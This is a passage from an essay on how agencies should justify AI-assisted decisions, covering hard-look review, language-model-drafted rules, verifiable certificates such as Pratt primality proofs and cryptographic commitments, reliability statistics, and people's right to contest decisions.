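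Public Citizen, a consumer group, redrew the curve with the last point at hour 13 and got an estimate for hour 11 close to the study's. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, Judge Garland (2007) held that the agency had broken the law twice. It had revealed its method only when it published the final rule, too late for anyone to comment, and it had never explained why it chose hour 17 or why it divided by that average. At the hearing, the agency's lawyer said it chose hour 17 because drivers in crashes after the twelfth hour had been driving for about 17 hours on average. That may well be a good reason, but Garland refused to consider it because the agency hadn't given it in time.

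He also declined to say whether the statistics were valid. Dividing by the average can't have caused the drop from a doubling to 30 per cent, since dividing two numbers by the same amount leaves their ratio unchanged. It did make the eleventh hour look less exceptional next to an average hour, because the average already included that hour. The court didn't need to work this out to find the steps arbitrary, because the agency had taken them without explanation.

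A trade report, AJOT's *Court of Appeals Voids Portions of HOS Rules*, predicted that the limit would return to ten hours, but the agency reissued the eleven-hour limit that December with a fuller explanation, much as the securities regulator had done after *Chenery*. Even so, the public could see how the agency had handled the most inconvenient number in its data, and Public Citizen could argue about it.

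### Second-order data

A machine-learning model may have no equivalent of hour 17. Its result depends on thousands or millions of fitted weights, and often no single weight embodies an assumption that a critic could change. An agency can still supply second-order data, meaning facts about how it designed, trained and tested the model rather than why the model gave a particular output. Scholars disagree about whether that is enough for hard-look review.

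*Machine Rulemaking*, a Note in the *Harvard Law Review* of May 2025, summarizes scholars' positions on whether an agency's use of AI can survive hard-look review. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in articles from 2017 and 2019, argue that a model's inscrutability is no barrier. In their view, an agency can show that it chose its data sensibly and that the model predicts well, judges already defer to agencies on technical matters, and the law has never required anyone to know what officials were thinking. Katherine Strandburg (2019) finds the difficulties more serious, but suggests that a description of the model's components, training data and test results could overcome them. David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho (2020), who examined tools in use at two federal agencies, doubt that after-the-fact lawsuits will produce systematic scrutiny and want a new system of accountability.

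The Note applies these general positions to three hypothetical rules. In one, the Securities and Exchange Commission trains a model to flag companies likely to break its regulations and notices that the model flags an unusual number of firms that lend securities for short periods. Past enforcement data and the staff's knowledge confirm the pattern, so the Commission requires those firms to disclose more. This rule raises no new legal problem, because the Commission can defend it without mentioning the model.

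The Food and Drug Administration's rule is a harder case. The agency trains a model on reports of side effects and runs it on hypothetical drugs. The model predicts serious harm to children from drugs that are taken by mouth, have a particular chemical structure and contain certain ingredients. Nobody knows why, and past data don't support the finding, but the model performed very well in earlier tests. The agency therefore requires extra testing and disclosure for any drug with all three features.

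In the remaining example, the Social Security Administration has a large backlog of disability claims. It trains a model on old claims and the decisions people made on them. In tests, the model is as accurate as human decision-makers on the claims it rates very likely or very unlikely to succeed. A new rule lets the model approve the very likely ones outright and move the very unlikely ones behind other claims in the queue.

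*Machine Rulemaking* concludes that both of these agencies could probably pass the formal test with second-order data, but that doing so would not serve the test's purpose, partly because judges may not understand the models. In a 2011 case about beluga whales in Cook Inlet, Alaska, a court could follow the government's population model because its variables stood for real things, such as deaths caused by killer whales. A judge reviewing a machine-learning model might have to decide whether the developers chose the right optimisation algorithm, which is a purely mathematical question.

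The Note's more basic objection is that careful design doesn't guarantee sensible output. Amazon spent years on a model to rank job applicants, trained it mostly on men's résumés and found that it marked down any résumé containing the word "women's". The engineers removed the faults they knew about, but abandoned the project because they couldn't be sure the model wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon could at least see what was wrong, whereas the agency might not notice if the drug model began making poor predictions about medicines not yet on the market.

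Defenders of such models reply that the law already gives officials broad discretion, and that nobody can guarantee they will use it well. The Note answers, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues do, that a model feels no pressure to justify itself. It adds that officials understand what a disability claim is for, so an official who found herself delaying only claimants called Daniel would realise that something had gone wrong. A model lacks this understanding, but the people who monitor it can supply some of it, and a monthly count of delayed claims would reveal the pattern fairly quickly.

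The Note also says that an agency can't tell which inputs matter to a given prediction, so a model might give no weight to a factor that Congress told the agency to consider. I think this is overstated, because developers can change one input, hold the rest constant and see whether the predictions change.

Such tests don't fully explain a prediction, but they would expose a model that ignored a factor entirely, and a court could reasonably insist on seeing the results.

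*Machine Rulemaking* is more persuasive on deference. Judges defer to an agency because it knows its subject and because some questions have no certain answer. The drug regulator knows about drugs, but its choice of training method is a matter of computer science, and a professor who submits a comment may know more about that. Using a complicated tool also doesn't make a question uncertain. If the Social Security Administration used a model to find the date of a claimant's last doctor's appointment, anyone could check the answer by reading the file, and a court would have no reason to be lenient under *Baltimore Gas*.

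The Note's remedy is scrutiny after the rule takes effect. Agencies would publish annual reports on the models they use, with error rates, statistics on the decisions and any strange outputs. People could then challenge an agency's decision to keep using a model, as well as its decision to adopt it. Congress could require these reports, though the Note calls this unlikely. People can already request such reports when they comment on a draft rule, and can later petition the agency to repeal the rule, but courts review refusals of those petitions very leniently.

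These reports would be only as good as the evidence that reaches the agency. People would eventually decide the delayed disability claims, so the agency could compare their decisions with the model's ratings, but nobody would routinely review the claims the model had approved. The drug rule would produce better evidence, since the extra testing it requires would gradually show whether the prediction was right.

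### Rules drafted by language models

In all three of the Note's examples, people still write the rule and defend it. Some officials now want language models to do that work. Ascher and Lewis describe one such effort in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, a proposal from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The proposal allowed twelve minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Senior officials at the Department of Transportation reportedly planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini in minutes or seconds.

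Ascher and Lewis argue that existing law already sets minimum standards for agencies that use language models. An agency that relies on a mathematical model must explain its assumptions and methods, as the trucking agency learned. By the same logic, an agency that relies on a language model should have to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. They add that the agency must genuinely consider the evidence and the public's comments, so officials who rubber-stamp a machine's draft would risk losing in court. They call their analysis provisional and acknowledge that full rubber-stamping may never happen. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies will still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

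Some of their case depends on faults such as invented facts and trouble with long documents. That part will weaken as models improve, but the demand for prompts will not. An instruction to "write the strongest case for rescinding this rule" would show that the conclusion came before the analysis, much as the point at hour 17 showed how the agency had flattened its curve. But agencies commonly leave internal drafts and advice out of the record, and they could try to exclude prompts on the same grounds.

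Coglianese and Lehr had defended machine learning, but Coglianese is much less comfortable with using chatbots to make policy. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, he describes asking ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit on ozone. It recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave plausible reasons. He thinks a court would reject a rule based on that answer alone, because the agency would not have reviewed the health evidence or compared the alternatives.

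Coglianese's two positions are consistent because both depend on validation. If an agency uses a tool for the same task thousands of times, it can measure how often the tool is right and compare that with how often people are right. Coglianese says that deliberately refusing to use a tool proven better would almost certainly be arbitrary. But the ozone limit is essentially a single national decision, so there is no success rate to measure. The agency still has to examine the likely consequences of each option, as it would have done before AI.

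Coglianese offers DOGE's review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs as a warning. Staff asked a language model which contracts were not "directly supporting patient care", and it apparently marked contracts for critical safety equipment as candidates for cancellation. The staff needed to know how ending a contract would affect patients, but they asked a question about wording. The analysis would have been inadequate even if a person had read the contracts. If an AI agent gathered the health studies on ozone, compared several possible limits and estimated the effects of each, the environmental agency would have much of what Coglianese asks for, and judges could review the work as they would a consultant's report.

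Arvind Salem's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026) opens with an Arkansas algorithm that wrongly cut disabled people's care, and raises a different worry. Agencies buy many of their AI systems from companies that keep the training data secret. Those data often include social media posts, some of them racist, so an agency that follows the system's advice may be relying on factors that Congress never allowed. Asking the system for its reasons won't settle whether this happened, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the advice.

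Salem accepts that human officials can hide improper reasons too. The Clean Air Act forbids the environmental agency to consider cost when it sets limits like the one for ozone, but its officials may do so anyway, perhaps without realising it. Courts address this by policing the agency's procedures. Salem doubts that this is enough for AI, since agencies can choose not to use it, and since oaths of office and whistleblower protections have no effect on software. Still, racist text in the training data doesn't establish that race affected a particular recommendation. An agency could test for that by changing the names or other signs of race in its inputs, and if a contract prevented such tests, a court would have good reason to distrust the results.

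### How hard judges look

All these arguments assume that judges take the test seriously. Gersen and Vermeule counted 64 Supreme Court rulings since the autumn of 1982 on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. The agency won 92 per cent of them. They regard *State Farm* as an outlier popular with law professors, and *Baltimore Gas* as the better guide to what the justices do.

Gersen and Vermeule also think the justices are right. Agencies are short of time, money and information, so an agency can have a good reason to pick an acceptable policy rather than look for the best one, if comparing all the options would take more time or money than it was worth. Gersen and Vermeule call this a second-order reason. They add that experts often know things they can't easily explain to a judge. Under their "thin" version of the test, an agency must act on reasons, but second-order reasons can be enough.

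Their argument was not about AI, but it would help an agency that used AI. Officials could say that the model had predicted well in tests, that investigating each prediction would take years and that the backlog was hurting people. On the thin view, that might be a complete defence of the Social Security rule. It would be a weaker defence of the trucking model, because the agency could have explained the choice of hour 17 in a sentence or two.

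The count is also weaker evidence about lower courts than about the Supreme Court. Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge that the justices hear an unusual selection of cases and that agencies do somewhat worse in the D.C. Circuit, where the trucking agency lost. A win rate also leaves out bad rules that agencies repaired or dropped because they expected a lawsuit. The procurement study described earlier suggests that having to justify a decision can change what officials do before any judge is involved.

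It is unclear whether the doctrine will last. In January 2026, four law professors debated it in The Regulatory Review's series *The Uncertain Future of Hard Look Review*. Richard Pierce warned that the Supreme Court's conservative majority might reconsider *State Farm*. He wants the justices to keep a strong duty of reasoned decision-making and apply it to the President as well, so that policy doesn't swing wildly with each election. Eric Claeys would welcome a reconsideration because he thinks hard-look review often lets judges second-guess choices that belong to politically accountable officials. Robert Glicksman would keep the review but separate its procedural demands from judgments about whether a policy is substantively arbitrary. William Buzbee considers it a central part of the rule of law in regulation.

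Claeys's objection is strongest when judges question a choice between values, such as how many jobs to risk for cleaner air. It is much weaker against a demand that an agency disclose its model, because voters can't hold officials accountable for a calculation they have never seen.

Bolinder favours very deferential review of policy choices but insists that judges treat questions of law separately. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a threshold or training target often contains an interpretation of the law, and a judge who decided what the statute meant might never need to understand the model.

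### The care-allowance model in court

Suppose the parents' group sues over the scoring rule. It would have a strong case under the trucking decision if the agency had kept its method secret until the rule was final, or had never explained why it chose a threshold of 0.50. The group could also argue that the threshold has no basis in the statute, and the judge would decide that question without deferring to the agency.

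A better-prepared agency would be much harder to challenge successfully in court. It could publish the model, explain the threshold and report that the scores agreed with experienced caseworkers in 90 per cent of test cases. It could also use a language model to help answer every comment in detail. Most judges would probably uphold that rule. But caseworkers who read the same files as the model would share any mistakes in those files, as in the drafting test that Slosser and his co-authors proposed.

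The parent could challenge the individual refusal instead, but the judge would normally be confined to the record, which lists the child as needing no care at night. The agency's explanation would therefore match the evidence it had. The parent would have had to discover the mistake and correct the file before the agency's final decision to get the mistake before a court.

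## The case for checkable correctness

Letters of reasons and hard-look review both depend on the decision-maker's own account of its reasoning. Defenders of checkable correctness would rather examine the result. They argue that if a sceptic can verify that an answer is right, nobody needs an explanation of how it was reached, and it doesn't matter whether a careful official, a lucky guesser or an inscrutable model produced it. A good check works even if the source of the answer is dishonest or incompetent. The argument is especially attractive when the explanation comes from a language model, which can generate a defence of either answer.

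The argument relies on many answers being far easier to check than to find. A certificate is evidence, delivered with an answer, that makes the answer easy to verify.

### How a certificate works

Suppose someone claims that 31 is prime. A sceptic can simply try dividing it by 2, 3 and 5, but that method becomes hopeless for numbers with hundreds of digits. In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt described a certificate that avoids it. For 31, the certificate consists of the prime factors of 30 (one less than 31), which are 2, 3 and 5, and a number called the witness, which is 3. The sceptic divides 30 by each factor, which gives 15, 10 and 6, and then works out what remainder four powers of 3 leave after division by 31:

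- 3³⁰ leaves 1
- 3¹⁵ leaves 30
- 3¹⁰ leaves 25
- 3⁶ leaves 16

The certificate is valid because 3³⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31, and 3⁶, 3¹⁰ and 3¹⁵ don't. A reader can check this without writing out the large numbers by discarding multiples of 31 at every step. 3³ is 27, which is 4 short of 31, so 3⁶ leaves the same remainder as (−4)², or 16. 3⁵ is 243, which is 5 short of a multiple of 31, so 3¹⁰ leaves (−5)², or 25. Multiplying 25 by −5 gives −125, which is 1 short of a multiple of 31, so 3¹⁵ leaves the same remainder as −1, which is 30. Squaring −1 gives a remainder of 1 for 3³⁰.

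The powers of 3 can be used to prove that 31 is prime. When divided by 31, 3³⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, but 3¹⁵, 3¹⁰ and 3⁶ do not. The remainders of 3, 3², 3³ and so on repeat in a cycle, and its length must divide 30 because 3³⁰ leaves 1. If the cycle were shorter than 30, its length would divide 15, 10 or 6, and one of those powers would also leave 1. So the cycle has 30 steps and includes every number from 1 to 30. Multiplying any of these numbers by 3 enough times gives a remainder of 1, which couldn't happen if the number shared a factor with 31. So no number from 2 to 30 divides 31.

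The sceptic doesn't need to know who suggested 3 or why. But a failed check would show only that the certificate was bad. If the witness were 2, the test would fail because 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31, even though 31 is prime.

A recent result in mathematics shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. A polynomial map takes, say, three numbers and produces three new ones by adding and multiplying. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that such a map can be reversed near every point if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is never zero. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller set out the Jacobian conjecture, which held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

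In July 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. It took up just 216 characters, as Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture* reports. Writing u for xy + 1, the map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- y²u(3u + 1) + zu³
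- 3xy²(3u + 1) + 3xzu² + y
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can multiply fractions can check that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can reverse that, because it would have to send one point back to two places. The remaining step, showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes some tedious algebra or a moment on a computer. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms all of this with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and extends the result to every dimension above three. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians don't need the model's reasoning to be sure that such a map exists, though they may still want to understand why it does.

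### From proofs to legal arguments

Bowers and Ludäscher want AI systems to supply checkable evidence in many fields. Their paper *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* proposes a framework, TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), in which a system returns an answer with an "evidence structure" that outsiders can examine without trusting the model. The user acts as a sceptic who can accept the evidence, test it with other software or ask for better evidence. The evidence varies by subject, from formal proof in mathematics to structured argument in law.

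Their mathematical example is a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about whether 474,397,531 is prime. The model first says yes and runs a short program to back this up. When the user remains doubtful, it produces a Pratt certificate with 46,305,020 as the witness. The user then asks why such a certificate proves anything, and the model explains the theory. Finally, it writes the certificate and the theorems behind it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The user now has to trust only Lean's proof checker, which many other people use and inspect.

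Their legal example is *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case. Deborah Laufer, who tests whether businesses comply with disability law, sued a hotel because its booking website lacked information about accessibility. She had no plans to stay there, so the hotel argued that she had suffered no injury and had no right to sue. Bowers and Ludäscher had a language model read 164 pages of legal briefs and turn them into a graph of 40 arguments, with 52 links where one argument attacks another and 40 where one supports another. For instance, the hotel argued that missing information is an injury only if it has further consequences, while Laufer argued that discrimination is an injury in itself. A sceptic can look up both passages in the briefs and check whether they conflict.

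The automatic checks on this graph are much weaker than the checks on the prime number. The model wrote a program to confirm that every link connects two existing arguments, but this doesn't test whether the arguments are actually related. The program also prints a message that the arguments follow the order in which the parties filed their briefs, but it never compares the two orders, and it lists two of the briefs in the wrong order. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to look at the code and decide whether to trust it.

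The model also counted 19 arguments against Laufer's right to sue and 21 in favour, and concluded that the case was close. Those totals are only the number of arguments in the hotel's two briefs and in the two briefs on Laufer's side, so one more brief from a supportive organisation would have changed the balance. The Supreme Court never settled whether Laufer had the right to sue, because it dismissed the case as moot in December 2023 after she dropped her claims.

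Bowers and Ludäscher accept that legal reasoning can't end in a proof, only in an assessment of "coherence and contestability". The graph could still help a lawyer find weak points, but it does so by helping people argue about the answer. It doesn't settle the answer the way the prime certificate settles whether a number is prime.

### One committed rule for everyone

Some proposals for decisions about people certify that officials followed their own rule, without judging whether the outcome is right. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of airport security officers who search everyone on a secret list and a random 5 per cent of other passengers. Even if the government publishes that rule, a passenger can't tell whether an officer followed it or just disliked the look of them. The post describes a cryptographic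 method that would let passengers verify afterwards that the rule had selected them, without learning whether they were on the list.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) develops this approach for government decisions in general. The first component is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency computes a short code from a document and publishes the code. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, and the agency can't later produce a different document that matches it.

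Before any claims arrived, the care-allowance agency could publish a commitment to its decision rule, which consists of the model and the threshold. For each claim, it would then publish a commitment to the file and another to the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the committed rule, applied to the committed file, gives the committed outcome, without revealing the rule, the file or the outcome. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, the agency has used the same rule for everyone. If the agency retrains the model, the commitment changes and outsiders can see when.

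This would stop an official from quietly raising the threshold to 0.60 for a family that had complained to the newspapers. It would also stop a corrupt tax authority from choosing whom it wants to audit and then designing a rule that selects them, a subtler abuse that Kroll and colleagues describe. A court could later order the agency to open the envelopes. The same methods can establish some facts about the rule itself, such as that a different gender would not have changed an applicant's credit score.

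Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods establish only procedural regularity, meaning that officials applied an announced set of rules consistently. Verifying a program in this way does not show that its specification is lawful or good policy, so an agency that applied an absurd threshold to everybody would pass.

### Statutes written as code

Legislators could write a rule in a formal language themselves, so that programmers don't have to interpret a statute. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) try this in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* with an EU rule that lets lorry drivers drive for up to nine hours a day, or up to ten on at most two days a week. Their formal version takes a list of a week's daily driving times and returns "true" if none is over ten hours and no more than two are over nine. Programmers could then prove that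 the software in a lorry's recording device always agrees with this definition, and a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle could check their proof.

Formalising the rule reveals problems that most readers would miss. The regulation defines a week as running from Monday to Sunday, but it measures a day's driving from one rest period to the next, so a "day" can begin on Sunday night and end on Monday. Suppose a driver has driven for ten hours twice in one week and starts another ten-hour stretch late on Sunday. That stretch is illegal if it counts towards the old week, but may be legal if it counts towards the new one. The regulation doesn't specify which week it belongs to, so whoever writes the software has to choose.

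The formal version also has a flaw, because it requires the limits to hold only if the list is a proper record of a week's driving. In formal logic, an "if-then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so the definition classifies a garbled record as lawful driving. A real system would presumably reject such records elsewhere, but a proof assistant would not flag software that accepted them, because the software would match the definition.

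Guintchev and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics can't establish whether a formal rule matches what its authors intended. They also discuss only conventional programs in areas where numbers describe people's behaviour well, and exclude discretionary powers and predictive software.

### "Undetermined" as an answer

In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) takes his answer to what a system should do without a certificate from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Brouwer held that nobody is entitled to assert or deny a mathematical statement without a construction that proves or refutes it. Most mathematicians would say that the digit 7 either appears infinitely often in π or it doesn't. Brouwer would not assert this, because nobody knows how to prove either alternative.

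Jülich proposes a similar rule for AI in high-stakes areas. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that the public can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and give a code for the reason. The certificate needs a technical part, which shows that the computation supports the answer, and a public part, which states where the evidence came from, what standard applies and how someone can challenge it.

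For a score, the technical part could be a range that provably contains the true value. The system may approve if the whole range is at or above the threshold, and may refuse if the whole range is below it. With a threshold of 0.50, a range from 0.35 to 0.41 would permit a refusal, but a range from 0.31 to 0.52 would not.

Jülich insists that a system needs this third answer if it might receive cases it can't settle, so the answer isn't just an optional setting for cautious developers. A system that must always answer yes or no, and must have a valid certificate for each answer, needs a way to settle every case it might receive.

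The rule's value depends on what uncertainty the range covers. Running the same model on the same file gives 0.38 every time, so a range that allowed only for rounding errors would be tiny, and the system could refuse the parent's claim. But suppose the agency also ran the model with the entry about night-time care reversed and got 0.56. If the range had to cover both results, the answer would be "Undetermined", and someone would have a reason to find out what happens at night. An agency that did this for every entry in every file would hardly ever reach a decision, so it would need a way to pick out the doubtful entries.

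Jülich warns that companies could also manipulate the rule. A company could narrow the range of cases its system covers, or cut the computing time allowed for finding certificates, and then present the resulting lack of decisions as caution. He wants outsiders to audit these settings. Families would also need the law to require a prompt decision by a person, or a provisional payment. Otherwise, an "Undetermined" result would leave the parent without money for care, just as a refusal would.

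### What could be certified in the parent's claim

Suppose that, besides its two conditions about care, the care-allowance statute sets an age limit for the child and a ceiling on the family's income, as benefit schemes often do. Certificates suit these extra conditions well. The civil registry could digitally sign the child's date of birth, and anyone could check the signature and work out the child's age. The tax authority could sign a statement of the family's income, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the income was below the ceiling without revealing the amount. Adding up the hours of care recorded in the file is also simple arithmetic.

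Even income needs some interpretation, because legislators or courts have to decide whether, for example, a one-off redundancy payment counts. Once they have decided, a program can apply their answer to every family.

The child's need for care is harder to certify. A signed record could prove that a particular assessor visited on 4 March and wrote down no care at night, but not that the assessor asked about nights or that the parent understood the question.

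"Most sensible" is even harder to check, because someone has to compare the parent with a visiting carer or a relative, based on things like the parent's job and how the child copes with strangers. Two conscientious caseworkers could agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions, and the statute contains no procedure a checker could run to decide between them. An argument graph might help them set out the considerations, but a caseworker would still have to decide which were stronger.

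If the agency replaced the phrase with a numerical rule, like the twenty-hour threshold described earlier, it could prove that a claim failed the rule. But the legislature didn't enact that rule, and a refusal marked "mathematically verified" might discourage the parent from pointing this out.

### Tested reliability as a substitute

When nobody can certify an individual answer, some philosophers would accept evidence that the system is usually right. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes several versions of this view before criticising it. Alex London points out that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work, and argues that choosing explainable systems over more accurate ones would leave some patients undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma think a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy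 dose recommended by a reliable system. By their standard, a model designed to detect criminality from people's faces would not count as reliable, however well it did in tests, because experts know that faces are not evidence of criminality.

Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. In one experiment he cites, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. This was largely because they stuck to their own answers when the system disagreed. In another, professional recruiters did worse and put in less effort with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate. Buijsman accepts that his objection fails if an opaque system improves the final decisions. It is also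 weak where the system decides alone.

But the parent would learn little from a high accuracy rate even if nobody interfered with the system's decisions. Suppose the agency tests its model on 10,000 claims for which it somehow knows the right answer, and the model gets 95 per cent right. Suppose also that 9,000 of the families qualify and 1,000 don't, and that the model's 500 mistakes are 400 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful payments. It refuses 1,300 families in total, so almost a third of its refusals are wrong. If all 500 mistakes had been wrongful payments, every refusal would have been right, but the accuracy rate would have been the same.

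The agency could publish a separate error rate for refusals, which would be more informative but still an average. If 300 of the qualifying families have files that leave out night-time care, and the model refuses 240 of them, it is wrong about those families four times out of five. The parent belongs to this group, but also to the group with a supportive doctor's letter and the group with a child at school, and each may have a different error rate. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. Here, the agency can't calculate the most relevant rate because it doesn't know which files are missing something.

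Even a known rate may be the wrong kind of evidence against an individual. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets and have no witnesses, but they sue one spectator for the entrance fee. There is a 50.1 per cent chance that he sneaked in, and civil courts normally ask only whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Yet it seems unfair to make him pay. If the organisers could win this case, they could win the same case against every spectator, including the 499 who had paid. The problem is known as the gatecrasher puzzle.

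A higher percentage doesn't clearly solve the problem. If 950 of the spectators had sneaked in, the organisers would still have the same evidence against the 50 who paid. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher have argued that the problem is that this evidence is insensitive to the truth, since the organisers would have it against the man even if he had paid. A witness who reported seeing him climb the fence would probably not have done so if he had come through the gate. Sceptics reply that all evidence is probabilistic, because witnesses are sometimes wrong too, and that courts rely on DNA matches.

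The parent's score is better evidence than the count at the rodeo because it depends on the parent's own file and might well have been higher if the file had been correct. In that respect the model resembles a witness, though it has only the file to go on. The 95 per cent figure is much more like the rodeo count. The agency could quote it to every family it refused, including the 400 it refused wrongly, and none of them could rebut it. The figure may be a good reason for the agency to use the model.

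### Who vouches for the facts and the rule

Every certificate depends on assumptions, which in the parent's case would include both the file and the rule. Even mathematicians have to check that a formal proof is about the right thing. Ramos and colleagues proved that the derivatives in their computer version were the ordinary derivatives of calculus, since otherwise they might have refuted a different conjecture from the one they intended. They could do this because calculus has exact definitions, whereas there is no exact definition of "most sensible" to compare with a formal rule.

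Defenders can fairly reply that false facts are a problem for the other standards too, since neither the better letter nor a court's review would have corrected the false entry. A commitment would at least record what the file contained on the day of the decision in a form that nobody could alter afterwards. The agency could also write to families before it ran the model, asking them to confirm or correct the facts it intended to use. A parent who read "no care at night" would probably object. Writing to families would take some time and postage, and it wouldn't work for information that has to stay secret, like the list at the airport.

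A reader of the Princeton CITP post asked why people who distrust the security agency's algorithm would trust its proof that the algorithm had worked properly. The post's author replied that any member of the public could run the check, so nobody would have to take an official's word for it. Most passengers wouldn't bother, but if enough of them did, someone would probably notice systematic cheating. Guintchev and colleagues make a similar argument for proof assistants. People do have to trust the proof assistant, but it is a relatively small program that experts have been debugging for decades, and the same program can check the software of many agencies.

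Kroll and colleagues argue that having to specify the rule in advance makes officials think harder about its effects and encourages public debate. Defenders can add that a certificate narrows any later dispute. If everyone can see that the agency did the arithmetic correctly and treated all families alike, the parent's lawyer can concentrate on whether the facts are true and whether the threshold fits the statute, questions that judges are much better at answering than they are at auditing software.

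This reply is strong only if the agency publishes the rule. The methods that Kroll and colleagues describe also work when the rule is secret, as it may need to be for tax audits or airport searches. If the care-allowance agency used them and kept its rule secret, the parent could be certain that it had applied the same rule to everyone without knowing what the rule was.

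## The case for reasons a person can contest

Defenders of contestability hold that a reason is adequate when it lets the affected person find a ground, gather evidence for it and get a ruling on it. A ground is a specific fault in the facts, the rule, the inference or the authority that would justify changing the decision. A proof that the agency applied one rule to everybody gives the parent no such ground for contesting the refusal.

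When the parent reads that the file records no care at night, they have a ground for contesting the decision. Their evidence might be a diary of broken nights or a letter from the child's doctor. Someone with the power to grant the allowance must then consider that evidence and rule on it. A reason can fail at any of these points. The score of 0.38 and the vaguer of the two letters described earlier suggest no ground. Even the better letter would help little if the only appeal went to a clerk who reran the same model on the same file.

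This standard has a practical advantage over the others because it lets the parent challenge the decision. Caseworkers, judges and proof checkers all work from the file, but only the parent knows what happens in the child's bedroom at night. The parent also has the most reason to look for a mistake.

### From due process to a right to contest

The idea that people should be able to contest the reasons for a decision comes largely from American procedural law. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) explains that agencies traditionally kept two procedures separate: individual decisions, where the person affected gets notice and a chance to be heard, and general rulemaking, where the public can take part. Both depend on clear statements of reasons. Citron argues that automated systems mix the two, because programmers alter the rules while turning them into code, and neither the public nor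 the courts can review the changes. A claimant could then win every argument about the facts and still lose because of a coding mistake. Citron therefore wanted officials to investigate the quality of their own systems, as a partial replacement for hearings.

*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes how programmers built wrong rules into benefits systems, usually by accident, and how the systems then cut people's benefits without explanation. The cuts were difficult to challenge because the systems kept no audit trail from which anyone could reconstruct a decision.

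Schoolteachers in Houston had a similar problem with a private company's statistical system, which scored them on their pupils' progress. The school district dismissed some teachers based on their scores, and the company treated its method as a trade secret. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts that twelve teachers and their union won a ruling in 2017 after arguing that they had too little information to challenge the dismissals meaningfully.

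In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside regulation of whole systems. They see merit in extending this right to decisions by private companies. They sort contest procedures into four types by whether the law fixes the details in advance or leaves them for later judgment, and whether it guarantees only a process or also a substantive right.

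For the care allowance, a precise rule about process might require the agency to answer every challenge within 30 days, while a looser standard might promise a "fair opportunity" to respond. A precise substantive right might guarantee the allowance to any family that proved care on four nights a week, while a looser one might require the agency to reverse unreasonable refusals. The 30-day rule would be the easiest to enforce, but the agency could comply by quickly refusing again.

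In 2021, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argued that explaining an algorithm isn't enough to make its decisions legitimate, because people also need justifications they can dispute. Their tool, Algocate, is meant to support such disputes by using stated norms to produce evidence for and against a decision. It needs a complete logical specification of those norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength, and nobody has either for a phrase like "most sensible".

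*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) models a challenge as a dialogue between the affected person and a representative of the institution. Each must answer the other's last argument with a stronger one, and whoever runs out of answers loses. The arguments can concern a false fact, the wrong rule, a mistake in applying the right rule, or a similar person who was treated better. The parent could tell the agency that it misrecorded the nights, that the statute contains no threshold of 0.50, or that a neighbour with the same circumstances gets the allowance.

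### Contest and recourse

Computer scientists have worked much more on recourse than on ways to contest decisions. Recourse is advice on what to change about oneself to get a different decision next time, as when a bank tells a customer to pay off another loan and apply again. A bank that gives this advice assumes its refusal was right, while a customer who contests the refusal raises the possibility that it was wrong.

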